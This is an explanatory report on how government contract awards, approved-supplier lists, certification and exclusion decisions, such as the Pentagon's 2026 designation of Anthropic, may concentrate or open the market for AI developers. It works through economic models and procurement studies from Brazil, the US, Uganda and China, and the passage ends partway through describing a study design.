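# How government selection and certification decisions reshape competition among AI developers

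## What do governments decide when they select or certify an AI developer?

Governments choose among AI companies by awarding contracts, keeping lists of approved suppliers, testing products before release, and occasionally banning one. A *selection decision* is a government's choice of which developers to buy from, list, endorse or exclude. A *certification* is an official finding that a product or firm meets a stated standard, whether or not the firm needs it in order to sell. A *licence* is a permission legally required to develop, sell or use a product.

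Officials usually make these decisions for reasons that have little to do with competition, such as an army's need for software or a regulator's wish to keep a dangerous product off the market. The decisions can still change competition, and economists have long studied this side effect in medicines, medical devices and weapons. The AI cases mostly date from 2025 and 2026, so there is much less evidence about them.

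### The developers, and the clouds that carry their models

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In mid-2025 the Pentagon bought from four of them, the makers of ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Grok (xAI). The official announcement, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*, described such firms as those that "lead development of the most advanced AI models and technologies". Meta and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also train large models and publish many of them for anyone to download.

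Many developers reach government through cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet and offer the developers' models alongside their other services. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Some cloud companies also invest in the developers. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at about $13bn and Amazon's in Anthropic at $8bn, with Google also an investor in Anthropic. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract that Smart AI Trends (2026), a blog, values at $9bn.

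Cloud services for federal use, including AI models hosted in a cloud, also go through FedRAMP, the US authorisation programme. A developer whose model runs in an already authorised cloud therefore has a shorter process for reaching federal customers than one that must seek authorisation from the beginning. Google both develops AI models and supplies cloud services.

### Five kinds of decision

The simplest decision is a contract award, in which an agency's officials choose a supplier under procurement law and agree to pay it. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200m each, a month after OpenAI received one of the same size, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported. The winners might receive far less, because the office could decline the options in each contract. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026),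 in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a study for the Brookings Institution, found that open competition was by far the most common route for federal AI contracts, but that agencies awarded a significant number without any competition. An award binds the agency and the winner, but private buyers can ignore it.

xAI gained something else at the same time: a place on the purchasing schedule of the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that negotiates purchases on behalf of the rest of the federal government. Any federal office could now buy xAI's products, Fortune (2025) reported. This is *preferred-vendor status*, a place on a list or framework from which agencies can buy without a new full competition. GSA officials decide who gets on the list, again under procurement law, and a place on it obliges nobody to buy, in government or outside.

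GSA's OneGov programme, which strikes government-wide deals with suppliers, works in a similar way. In September 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, planned to expand its use of AI after a OneGov agreement with OpenAI. It kept access to four AI tools, so the deal did not make OpenAI its only supplier (Jamison, 2026, *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*). Small firms can also get OneGov deals, but GSA did not sign one directly until October 2026, when it made a deal with a Maryland company that runs until September 2028 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). By August, GSA had already agreed to extend some of its existing deals (Robles, 2026, *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B*).

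A government can also endorse a developer, or test its models, without buying anything. It does this through a voluntary agreement between an agency and the company, which puts no obligation on any buyer. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, an AI research effort, comes close to this. Host (2026), in *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*, reports that companies contribute to it in the hope of earning revenue later. In the meantime, they get a working relationship with officials who may later have money to spend.

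A mandatory licence or approval, by contrast, applies to every buyer. A legislature passes a law under which nobody may have a product until an agency approves it, as with medicines. Economists call such rules *approval regulation*. Licences for AI models are mostly still proposals, but a US order of June 2026 had a similar effect. The Commerce Department, which runs most US export controls, told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two new models called Mythos and Fable. Anthropic suspended both worldwide within hours and they stayed offline for 19 days, according to Weiss Ratings' investor newsletter article *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Private customers in the United States therefore lost access too.

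Last, a department head or the president can exclude a named supplier. One way is a *supply chain risk designation*, a formal finding that lets an agency keep a supplier's products out of its own systems and its contractors' covered work. The Pentagon gave Anthropic this designation in early 2026, after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Grogan gives two legal bases for the Anthropic designation, a defence procurement statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) and a broader federal statute on the security of information technology supply chains (41 U.S.C. § 1323). Courts have so far disagreed about whether it was lawful.

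Exclusion can affect a supplier's private sales because many large companies are also federal contractors, and others may not want to appear to side against the government in a dispute. A bank or hospital with no federal work remains formally free to buy from the supplier. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to ask for extra contractual protection, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

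### A small market and a very large one

How much these decisions matter depends on the size of the government market. Denford and colleagues found 1,743 federal contracts that took effect between September 2023 and March 2026 and had "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. Agencies had legally committed ("obligated") $7.2bn to them. Their potential value was $91.8bn, and the Pentagon accounted for 98.9% of that. Most of the potential value is in contracts under which the agency prices each order separately, so it is a poor guide to actual spending.

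The committed sum is a little under $3bn a year. By comparison, the federal government committed about $793bn on contracts of all kinds in fiscal year 2025, according to *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025* (2026) from GAO, Congress's audit office.

These totals are rough. A search for the words "artificial intelligence" misses models that agencies buy through general cloud contracts and includes contracts in which AI is a minor part. GovWin IQ's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) put federal AI obligations at $5.6bn over three fiscal years. Denford and colleagues counted only $675m over about 20 months of the same period. The longer period cannot explain so large a gap, so the two counts must define an AI contract differently.

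The commercial market is far larger on any of these counts. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had a revenue run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) of $105bn in August 2026, up from $30bn at the start of the year. By the end of October, Anthropic's run rate alone was about $81bn, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

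US federal AI commitments equal roughly 3% of the combined revenue of two developers. This overstates what developers earn from the US government, since much of the money goes to contractors such as Booz Allen Hamilton and Palantir. If the true federal figure were five times higher, it would still equal only about a seventh of the two firms' revenue. These figures exclude AI purchases by other governments.

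The single awards look smaller still. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0bn (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). At that pace, the company takes in $200m, the full ceiling of its Pentagon contract, in a little over a day. The developers were smaller when the Pentagon made the awards, but the money still wasn't decisive. For OpenAI, $200m was about 1.5% of its $13bn run rate in August 2025.

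Anthropic has said that the government's actions against it could cost it billions of dollars, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. The lost contract had a ceiling of $200m, so most of the feared damage would have to come from other buyers, especially private ones. Anthropic has a strong reason to estimate its losses high during a lawsuit, and its revenue has kept growing very fast since the designation. The claim is still useful because it suggests how a decision in a small market could matter in a large one.

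### Measuring concentration

*Market concentration* is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Denford and colleagues found that 87% of the vendors in their federal data held only one or two AI contracts, which they took as a sign of a healthy market. But they also found that a small number of firms held a significant amount of the contract value, so counting firms is not enough to measure concentration.

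The standard measure is the *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, or HHI: take each firm's percentage share of the market, square it, and add up the squares. The index runs from near 0, for a market of countless tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly (100 squared). Suppose four firms hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market. Then

HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the leader accounts for more than half of the total here. Four equal firms would score 2,500, the lowest score possible for a four-firm market. The 2023 US merger guidelines treated markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

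If the government excludes the firm with a 10% share, the effect on market concentration depends on how private buyers respond. Suppose government purchases make up 3% of this market and are split among the four firms in the same proportions as all other purchases. If no private buyer reacts, the excluded firm loses 0.3 percentage points, its rivals gain them in proportion to their size, and the HHI rises from 3,000 to about 3,013, a change hardly anyone would notice. If every private buyer follows the government's lead, the excluded firm disappears from the market, the other three end up with about 44%, 33% and 22%, and the HHI reaches roughly 3,580.

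AI markets may also concentrate without government action. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) gives the standard reasons. A model costs a great deal to develop and very little to copy, and it can improve with use, so the leading firm can spread its costs over more customers and learn more from them. A rise in the HHI after a government decision is therefore weak evidence that the decision caused it.

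### What could change, and why it bears on safety

Selection and certification could affect competition in three ways. The most obvious is concentration, which could happen if private buyers follow the government's choice and the chosen firms gain a growing share of the whole market.

Early winners might also become hard to displace. An *incumbent* is a firm already established in a market, and an *entrant* is one trying to get in. Once an agency's staff know one supplier's product and its contractors have built on it, moving to another supplier takes money and time, which is called the *switching cost*. *Lock-in* occurs when this cost keeps a buyer with a supplier it would not otherwise choose. Incumbents may also gain influence over the rules, which can lead to *regulatory capture*, where a regulator acts in the interest of the firms it regulates. None of this necessarily changes the HHI,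 which would stay constant if four firms each kept a quarter of the market for decades while no entrant got in.

The remaining possibility is a race to pass official tests. If a certificate gives developers access to a market, they will want it quickly. Many may get it, so the market could become less concentrated while developers put more of their effort into passing the tests.

These decisions matter for safety because safety work is expensive and its benefits spread well beyond the firm that pays for it. A developer that spends months checking whether its model can help with a cyberattack, or how it behaves when it is not being monitored, delays a product that rivals may ship first. Having fewer rivals might ease that pressure, and a secure income can fund research that has no quick return. But a supplier whose customers cannot leave has less to lose from a careless release, and a new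 entrant may never get the chance to show that it is more careful. Money spent on passing an official test is well spent if the test detects real dangers, but otherwise it may be diverted from work that would have found them.

A government's grounds for choosing a developer do not always favour caution. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic warned investors its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, so the warning does not show how likely the backlash is. But if other developers believe the warning, they will think a public safety commitment can lose them customers.

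## How can one government decision change a whole market?

US federal AI contracts equal only a few percent of the leading developers' revenue, so the money alone can hardly reshape the market. To do that, a government decision has to change what a developer can build, what private buyers believe about its products, what it costs to stay in business, or how hard it is for customers to leave. Economists have modelled all of these effects for decades, though their models are simple and fit AI markets only partly. Under some conditions, the models predict more competition after a government decision.

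### Money, data and experience

A supplier may leave a government project with data, software or know-how that it can use for private customers. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, worked out the logic for Chinese facial recognition companies. These firms need enormous numbers of pictures of faces, and the police agencies that hire them have exactly that. In the model, a firm makes commercial software, q_c, and government software, q_g:

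q_c = F_c(d_g, d_p, s, n_c; X, C)

q_g = F_g(d_g, d_p, s, n_g; X, C)

Here d_g is the government data that come with the contract, d_p is the firm's private data, and s covers other inputs that serve both government and commercial work, such as data management tools. The terms n_c and n_g are the staff and equipment that the firm assigns to commercial and government work, respectively. X and C describe the firm and the contract. The government data appear in both equations because an algorithm trained on police video can also recognise faces in shops. Each hour of an engineer's time counts in only one equation because time spent on the police project can't be spent on the shop product.

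A government contract can help or hurt a firm's private business. Suppose a firm moves 20 of its 100 engineers to government work. Its commercial output falls by a fifth unless the data and tools from the contract make the other 80 more productive, and they need to become 25% more productive to make up the loss. Beraja and colleagues allow for both outcomes, and for no effect if the firm's own data are a good enough substitute for the government's. They found that contracts that came with more surveillance video led firms to produce more commercial software.

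It isn't clear how much of this applies to frontier developers. An agency that buys chatbot subscriptions may not give the developer any training data. Experience probably carries over better, because a developer that has learned to run its models on closed government networks can offer something similar to a bank. Contract revenue might lead a small firm that cannot borrow to start new projects, but it won't do so for a developer that can already raise capital for every project it thinks profitable.

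An early lead can also fade. *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models rivals that improve their products by learning from customer data, and finds that the advantage depends partly on the shape of the learning curve. If a firm learns most of what it can from the first year of data, a rival that starts a year late soon catches up. The advantage also depends on whether one customer's data improve the product for everyone or only for that customer. A supplier that has learned to handle one ministry's paperwork may have learned little that is useful to a hospital. *Is knowledge power?*, a plainer account by Hagiu and Wright, concludes that learning from data does not guarantee a lasting barrier to entry.

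### A public sign of quality

Most private buyers cannot easily check whether an AI product is secure or reliable. If they think a government has checked, they can treat its decision as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the check separates good products from bad ones.

Suppose there are 100 products, 50 good and 50 bad, and buyers cannot tell which are which. An official test passes 90% of the good products and 30% of the bad ones, so 45 good products and 15 bad ones pass. A buyer who sees a pass can be 75% confident that the product is good:

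45 / (45 + 15) = 0.75

Of the 40 products that fail, 5 are good and 35 are bad, so failing lowers the buyer's confidence that a product is good from 50% to 12.5%. The buyer's confidence in an untested product stays at 50%.

A buyer who needs to be 70% confident that a product is good will reject every untested one. If the government has tested only ten products, picked at random, about six will have passed. This buyer will choose only among those six, even though about 45 of the 90 untested products are good. Most of the concentration in this example comes from the shortage of tests, because 60 products would have qualified if the government had tested all 100.

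The effect on untested firms depends on why the buyer needs 70%. A buyer who always needed 70% would have bought nothing before the test existed, since every product stood at 50%, so the test creates a market for this buyer. Untested firms lose sales only when buyers who used to accept 50% raise their requirements because certified products are available. For instance, an insurer might push a hospital to raise its requirement, or a manager might want an official certificate to point to if something goes wrong.

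Untested firms do even worse if anyone can apply for the test. Viscusi (1978) showed in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification* that voluntary certification "unravels from the top down". Sellers of the best products certify first, which lowers the average quality of the remaining products and gives the best of those sellers a reason to certify too. Suppose that 40 of the 50 good producers in the example apply, but only 20 of the 50 bad ones do. That leaves 10 good and 30 bad products untested, so an untested product has a 25% chance of being good. When officials choose whom to test for their own reasons, a missing certificate is much weaker evidence of low quality.

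A contract award is usually weaker evidence of a product's quality than a test. An agency may pick a supplier because it is cheap or was already on a list. If agencies chose 60% of good products and 50% of bad ones, an award would raise a buyer's confidence that a product is good from 50% to only about 55%. An exclusion after a political dispute is also poor evidence about reliability, although buyers who do federal work may have other reasons to leave.

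Buyers can still overreact. Two independent passes of the official test would justify 90% confidence. But if two agencies choose the same supplier because they relied on a single test, the second choice adds no evidence, and the buyer's confidence should stay at 75%. A buyer who counts the choices separately will be too confident in a firm whose main advantage was that officials tested it early.

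### Compliance costs that do not grow with sales

Passing an official test costs money, and much of that cost may be the same for a firm with a thousand customers as for one with a million. Economists often study fixed costs with the Cournot model, in which firms decide how much to sell and the price adjusts until buyers take it all. Assume that buyers together spend S a year on the product whatever its price, and that N identical firms each pay a yearly fixed cost F. The price then settles at N/(N − 1) times the cost of producing one unit. Each firm has revenue of S/N and keeps 1/N of it after production costs, so

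profit per firm = S/N² − F

Firms enter a market until profit falls to zero. This happens when N = √(S/F), where N is the number of firms, S is the size of the market and F is the fixed cost of entry. *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) takes this formula from the economist John Sutton.

In a $10bn market where each firm has a fixed cost of $100m, ten firms survive. If certification costs each firm a further $300m a year, only five can cover their costs. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, a level the 2023 US merger guidelines would class as highly concentrated. A certificate costing $21m a year would leave nine firms.

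| Market revenue (S) | Fixed cost per firm (F) | Firms | HHI | Price above unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $100m | 10 | 1,000 | 11% |
| $10bn | $121m | 9 | 1,111 | 12.5% |
| $10bn | $400m | 5 | 2,000 | 25% |
| $40bn | $400m | 10 | 1,000 | 11% |

Because of the square root, the fixed cost has to quadruple to halve the number of firms. Market growth offsets the higher cost, so if the market also quadruples, it has room for ten firms again. Certification may bring some of that growth by attracting careful buyers who previously bought nothing. The market would need to grow by 21% to offset the $21m certificate, which is conceivable, but by 300% to offset the $300m one.

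The new cost also matters less where firms already spend a great deal. In a hypothetical $100bn market where staying at the frontier costs each developer $5bn a year, four firms survive, and adding $300m to each firm's costs still leaves four. A $300m certification bill is a minor expense for a frontier developer, but it could put a startup that wants to sell a specialised model out of business.

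The formula treats all firms as identical, so it cannot show this difference. A cost of $300m a year is 6% of sales for a firm with $5bn in sales and 60% for one with $500m. *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure* (Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker, 2015) models rules that require companies to get consent before using personal data. In the model, the rules impose costs on every firm but hurt small and new firms most, especially in markets such as the advertising-funded internet, where users pay no price that could adjust.

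Such rules can cost little overall and still burden small firms more than large ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies of the EU's data protection law, one of which found that production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. The review treats the heavier burden on small firms as the more robust finding. Legislators can correct for this burden, as India's data protection law does by reserving the heaviest duties for the largest processors of data, although the government has to designate them.

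A more serious problem for AI is that the formula takes F as given, when developers choose most of it themselves. Ford and Stern explain that once a market passes a certain size, firms may start to compete by spending more and more on quality, and the number of firms can then fall as the market grows. In their simulation buyers still gained, because quality rose faster than price. AI seems to be this kind of market. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes a cycle in which computing power produces better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for the next generation. If developers spend whatever the market allows, the last row of the table is too optimistic, and growth in AI revenue won't necessarily make room for more developers.

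Having fewer firms isn't always worse. In *Market Structure, Scale Economies and Industry Performance*, Amir (2002) found that in Cournot markets with economies of scale, a finite number of firms maximises welfare. In the $10bn example, the total benefit to buyers and sellers is greatest where N²(N − 1) = S/F, or five firms when the fixed cost is $100m. Free entry brings in ten, which is too many because each newcomer takes most of its sales from rivals while duplicating their fixed costs.

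Cutting the field to five firms is not enough to make a $300m certificate worthwhile for the public. The five remaining firms together spend $1.5bn a year on certification, while the gain from having fewer firms, after allowing for higher prices, is only about $0.3bn. The testing itself would have to be worth the remaining $1.2bn for the public to break even. The calculation also ignores the variety and innovation that extra firms may bring.

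### Bidding low now to charge more later

Klemperer's *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005) attributes switching costs to investments that a buyer would have to repeat for a new supplier. For an agency that uses AI, these might be staff training, a security review, or software written for one model.

Suppose an agency needs an AI service for two years. Any supplier can provide it at a cost of $10m a year, and changing supplier after the first year would cost the agency $4m. Suppliers cannot commit in advance to a second-year price. In the second year, the existing supplier can charge almost $14m, because switching to a rival that charges $10m would cost the agency $14m in total. Suppliers foresee this $4m profit and compete for it at the start, which drives the opening bid down to $6m.

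*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer 2006) shows that, in general, the winning supplier charges c₁ − s in the first period and c₂ + s in the second, where c₁ and c₂ are its costs in the two periods and s is the switching cost. The paper calls this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. The agency in the example pays $20m over the two years, the same as it would have paid without a switching cost, so a very low opening bid does not by itself prove that a supplier is trying to drive out rivals.

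The reassuring part of this result holds only if suppliers can afford to lose $4m in the first year, which a small developer may not be able to do, and if rivals stay equally efficient. If a rival cut its costs to $7m before the second year, moving to it would still cost the agency $11m in all, and the existing supplier could charge less than that and make a profit. The rival could win only if its costs fell below $6m. Klemperer reports that most theoretical models predict higher profits and lower social welfare when there are switching costs, but that there is little convincing evidence outside a few laboratory experiments.

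Procurement rules can increase or reduce an incumbent supplier's advantage. Greenstein (1990), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement*, studied US agencies' purchases of mainframe computers in the 1970s. When a new supplier offered an incompatible machine, officials typically estimated the cost of conversion and added it to that supplier's bid. This protected the agency's budget but also favoured the incumbent. The General Services Administration, which supervised many of the purchases, allegedly gave conversion costs little weight, and agencies complained that this led to unnecessary switching.

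Agencies tended to buy again from the same company, and compatibility with their existing machines mattered as much as whether the company was their current supplier. Many agencies with very old IBM computers, which had few compatible successors, moved to other companies. Those that could upgrade to a compatible IBM machine stayed about as often as other companies' customers did. Greenstein warns that no study of this kind can measure lock-in directly, since a buyer may return to a supplier because it liked the product.

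One buyer's purchase affects others when a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it, a pattern economists call a *network effect*. A defence contractor has a reason to use the same AI system as the agency it reports to, and software companies have a reason to write tools for the system with the most users. Farrell and Klemperer argue that early adopters have more influence than later ones in such markets, which can come to be dominated by a single supplier and then become very hard to enter. A large early government purchase could therefore affect the market far more than its price suggests.

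Whether AI models have strong network effects is uncertain. Many customers use several models at once, as the Office of Personnel Management does with its four AI tools, which makes the market less likely to tip toward one developer. Customers may instead get stuck with one model because they have learned how it behaves. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory in which a company builds an application on one developer's model and finds the next version cheaper to build on the same model. When this learning effect is strong enough, the developer charges a low fee at first so that the customer gains experience, and recovers the money later.

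A government subsidy for using AI can leave the customer paying more than before in this situation. Xu and colleagues show that the developer may raise its fee by more than the subsidy and release less of the technical information that would help the customer move to a rival. The developer finds it harder to keep the customer if experience with one model is also useful with another.

Lock-in may also affect safety. In the model in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), a buyer that cannot credibly threaten to leave monitors less, which gives its supplier less reason to reduce harm.

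Switching costs can also help newcomers. A supplier with many locked-in customers is reluctant to cut its price, because the discount would also go to customers who would have stayed anyway. An entrant can then undercut it and win new customers, which Klemperer calls the "fat-cat" effect. In the model in *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1988), the firm with attached customers typically concentrates on them and leaves new buyers to its rival.

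This works only if the established supplier has to charge old and new customers the same price, and it favours small-scale entry. A developer that has to win over its rivals' customers to cover its costs still faces the switching cost. Much depends on how many buyers are choosing for the first time, and in AI a large share probably are. You and Bye's estimates imply that more than two-thirds of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate in August 2026 had been added since the start of the year, although some of the growth came from existing customers who spent more.

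### How official approval can help newcomers

A test can be most valuable to an unknown firm. Suppose buyers are 85% confident in an established developer because of its record, and 50% confident in an unknown one. A buyer who needs 70% will consider only the established developer. If the unknown firm takes the test described earlier and passes, confidence in it rises to 75%, and the buyer now has two possible suppliers. The established firm has little to gain from the same test, and failing would cut confidence in it to about 45%. The unknown firm cannot benefit in this way if the government tests only the firms it already buys from.

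Entrants may also save money by going later. The first applicant often has to work out with officials what evidence they will accept and how to produce it. If the agency publishes what it learned, other developers can copy the method. If certification cost $300m a year while the methods were new and $21m once everyone knew them, the $10bn market would have room for five firms at first and nine later. But every developer would prefer somebody else to go first.

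Being early has other disadvantages. Klemperer (1987), in *Entry Deterrence in Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*, showed that a firm with the right to enter early can earn less over time than an otherwise identical firm that has to wait. But the first applicant may gain an advantage if the agency keeps its methods confidential or builds its test around that applicant's product.

A compulsory standard, unlike a voluntary certificate, can remove the worst products from a market. In 1979 Leland analysed markets in which buyers cannot judge quality before they buy. Suppose a good product costs $70 to make and is worth $100 to a buyer, while a bad one costs $20 and is worth $30. If half the products are good, a buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $65. Good producers cannot cover their costs at that price, so they leave and only bad products remain. A standard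 that bans the bad products lets the good producers return and charge up to $100.

Leland found that minimum standards raise welfare in some markets of this kind, but not all. A buyer who wanted only the $30 product now has nothing to buy. Leland also warned that if the industry sets the standard, it is likely to be too high. Established firms can gain from a demanding rule that keeps others out. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that good products can disappear in this way but disputed the case for licensing. Metzger found that if suppliers' opportunity costs are decreasing, the market does not generally supply too little quality and licensing is not always desirable.

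A standard can also sharpen competition among the firms that meet it. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) models firms that choose a quality level and then compete on price. In the model, a minimum standard forces low-quality sellers to improve. High-quality sellers, who already met the standard, also improve to stay ahead of cheaper rivals, but the quality gap still narrows. Price competition therefore intensifies, and all consumers end up better off. Ronnen adds that the case for a standard is stronger when high-quality products also benefit people other than the buyer, as safety products do.

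Ronnen's result depends heavily on how firms compete. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, kept the fixed cost of developing quality but had firms compete by choosing quantities, as in the calculation of surviving firms above. In that model, a mildly restrictive standard always reduces total welfare. AI developers fall somewhere between the two models. They publish prices, as in Ronnen's, but they also commit to computing capacity well in advance, which is closer to Valletti's. Ronnen's result also requires the low-quality sellers to stay and meet the standard. If they can't afford to, the market loses competitors, as it does when certification costs rise.

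Each mechanism can therefore push in either direction, depending on conditions that officials partly control.

| Mechanism | Concentrates the market when | Opens the market when |
|---|---|---|
| Money, data and experience | Government work also improves the winner's private products, and rivals cannot get similar data or finance | The winner is a small firm that could not otherwise have paid for its product, or the contract draws staff away from a leader's private business |
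| Public sign of quality | Few firms can take the test, and buyers start to avoid untested products | Any firm can take an accurate test cheaply, and buyers would otherwise trust only familiar names |
| Fixed compliance costs | The cost is large compared with what firms already spend and is the same for firms of every size | Duties are lighter for small firms, later applicants can reuse earlier methods, or certification brings in new buyers |
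| Switching costs | Most buyers already have a supplier, and what they have learned is useless with another | Many buyers are choosing for the first time, and established suppliers must charge everyone the same price |

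## Do firms that win government contracts pull ahead of their rivals?

Small firms usually grow after winning a government contract, and the best studies can show that the contract caused the growth. There is much less evidence on large firms. The most careful study of AI companies covers Chinese makers of facial recognition software, which differs greatly from general-purpose models.

The effect of winning a contract is hard to measure because governments don't hand out contracts at random. Officials may pick the best firms, which would have grown anyway, or the best-connected ones, which may be worse than their rivals. A simple comparison of winners with other firms mixes up the effect of the contract with the reasons for winning it.

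### Brazilian auctions that end at random

Ferraz, Finan and Szerman (2015), in *Procuring Firm Growth*, got around this problem by studying the website through which Brazil's federal agencies buy standard goods such as medicines and building materials. Firms undercut each other's prices, and the lowest bid wins. In the final phase, which lasts up to 30 minutes, a computer ends the auction at a random moment that neither the bidders nor the auctioneer knows in advance. Bidders must type each new bid by hand, which takes at least six seconds. When two firms keep undercutting each other by tiny amounts, luck largely determines which one wins.

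Ferraz and colleagues called an auction close if the winner and the runner-up both bid in the last 30 seconds and their bids differed by less than 0.5%. About 265,000 auctions qualified. The winners and runners-up had similar numbers of employees, past growth and past success at auctions. If these auctions had ended 12 seconds earlier, the eventual runner-up would have won 48% of them and the eventual winner 40%.

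They then matched the auctions from 2004 to 2010 with employment records for over 47,000 firms, and used each firm's luck in close auctions to isolate the effect of winning. Winning at least one contract in a quarter raised employment growth in that quarter by 2.2 percentage points, nearly doubling the usual rate of about 2.4%. A simpler comparison that didn't use the close auctions gave an estimate of only 1.0 point. This estimate may be lower because firms seek government work when private orders are weak, which makes the contracts look less useful than they are.

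Most of the contracts lasted about a year, but two years after a win, a firm's total growth was still almost 4 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. Winning one contract also led firms to win more. In the 30 days after a close auction, the winner won contracts worth about 60% more than the runner-up's, and a year later the gap was still about 30%. Winners entered more auctions, in more cities and for more kinds of product.

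The 2015 paper measured jobs but had no data on sales. A 2021 version found that private sales grew as much as total sales, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's article *Well-Designed Public Procurement Can Open Markets* (2025). In the abstract of a later talk, *Procuring Firm Growth*, Ferraz added that firms did not come to depend on government contracts, and attributed the lasting growth to spending on investment, inventory and advertising.

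These firms were tiny compared with any frontier developer. The median firm had three employees before the online auctions began, and the average firm's quarterly winnings slightly exceeded its monthly wage bill. Firms less than five years old gained twice as much as firms aged 5 to 15, and more than four times as much as firms over 25. The Pentagon's AI contracts are small relative to a frontier developer's revenue, so the money probably wouldn't have a comparable effect.

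### Large firms, and firms that drop private customers

Briganti, Dwyer and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down the US Employment Multiplier Using Micro-Level Data*, studied US federal contracts from 2006 to 2019. They had no random auctions, so they kept only contracts the winner was unlikely to have counted on. Each had to be new, separate from any existing agreement, and open to competition, with at least two offers. Only 6% of federal contract spending met all four criteria.

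Firms with fewer than 150 employees hired staff after winning a contract and often kept them after it ended. They also borrowed more, at lower interest rates, which suggests that a shortage of credit had been holding them back.

Briganti and colleagues found no statistically significant effect for larger firms and concluded that these firms respond little to contracts. Their data don't really support that conclusion, because the sample had only 175 large firms. The estimated number of jobs per dollar was about six times higher for large firms than for small ones, but the estimate was very uncertain. The study therefore doesn't establish what a contract does for a large firm.

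Winning a government contract can also reduce a firm's sales to other customers. *Government demand and firm growth* (Hoekman, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2026) uses Ugandan tax records from 2012 to 2019 to compare firms that had just started selling to the government with firms that would start later. In the first year, new suppliers' total sales rose by about 90%, while their sales to everyone else fell by about 72% and did not begin to recover for three years. Value added per worker did not improve. Firms that started selling to a large private company kept their other customers. In a survey of 236 government suppliers, most said the government paid more than private buyers did, and many were short of capacity.

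The exact figures are hard to take literally. Together they imply that the government bought about 85% of a new supplier's output, yet Hoekman and colleagues put average sales to the government at 9% of total sales in a related sample. The method behind the figures uses logarithms, which give very heavy weight to firms whose private sales fall to almost nothing, and this may explain the mismatch. The direction of the change is more believable than its size, since it held up under several other ways of choosing comparison firms. But Ugandan firms chose when to start selling to the government, so the design is weaker than the Brazilian study's.

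Hoekman and colleagues review mixed results from other countries. Government work temporarily displaced private sales in Spain and Kenya, though Kenyan firms later recovered and grew. It did not displace private sales in Ecuador, and Korean suppliers sold more to private customers because government work had improved their reputation.

A firm's ability to expand probably explains some of these differences. An AI developer short of computing power could face the same choice as the Ugandan firms, because a chip handling an agency's requests cannot serve a bank at the same time. But US federal orders are too small a part of the leading developers' business to displace much of their other work.

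### Chinese police contracts and commercial software

The study by Beraja and colleagues is the most relevant here because it covers AI companies and measures what they later sold to private customers. The researchers identified 7,837 Chinese firms that made facial recognition products and searched about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those firms' names. The main analysis covers the 919 firms whose first government contract came from a police force or another public security agency.

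The contracts don't state how much data the firm received, so Beraja and colleagues used surveillance cameras as a proxy. They counted the high-resolution cameras that local governments in each prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) had bought before the contract date, and divided by the population. They called a contract "data-rich" if the result was above the median and "data-scarce" otherwise. Cameras per person is a sensible measure because a dense network films the same face many times, which makes the video more useful for training.

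Researchers measured innovation by counting the software products that firms had registered with China's industry ministry. They labelled 13,000 products by hand and trained a model to sort the rest into commercial, government and general-use software.

The basic problem is that a police contract brings a firm money, prestige and contacts as well as data. Beraja and colleagues dealt with this through a *triple-difference* design, which makes three comparisons:

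1. Count a firm's commercial products before and after its first police contract.
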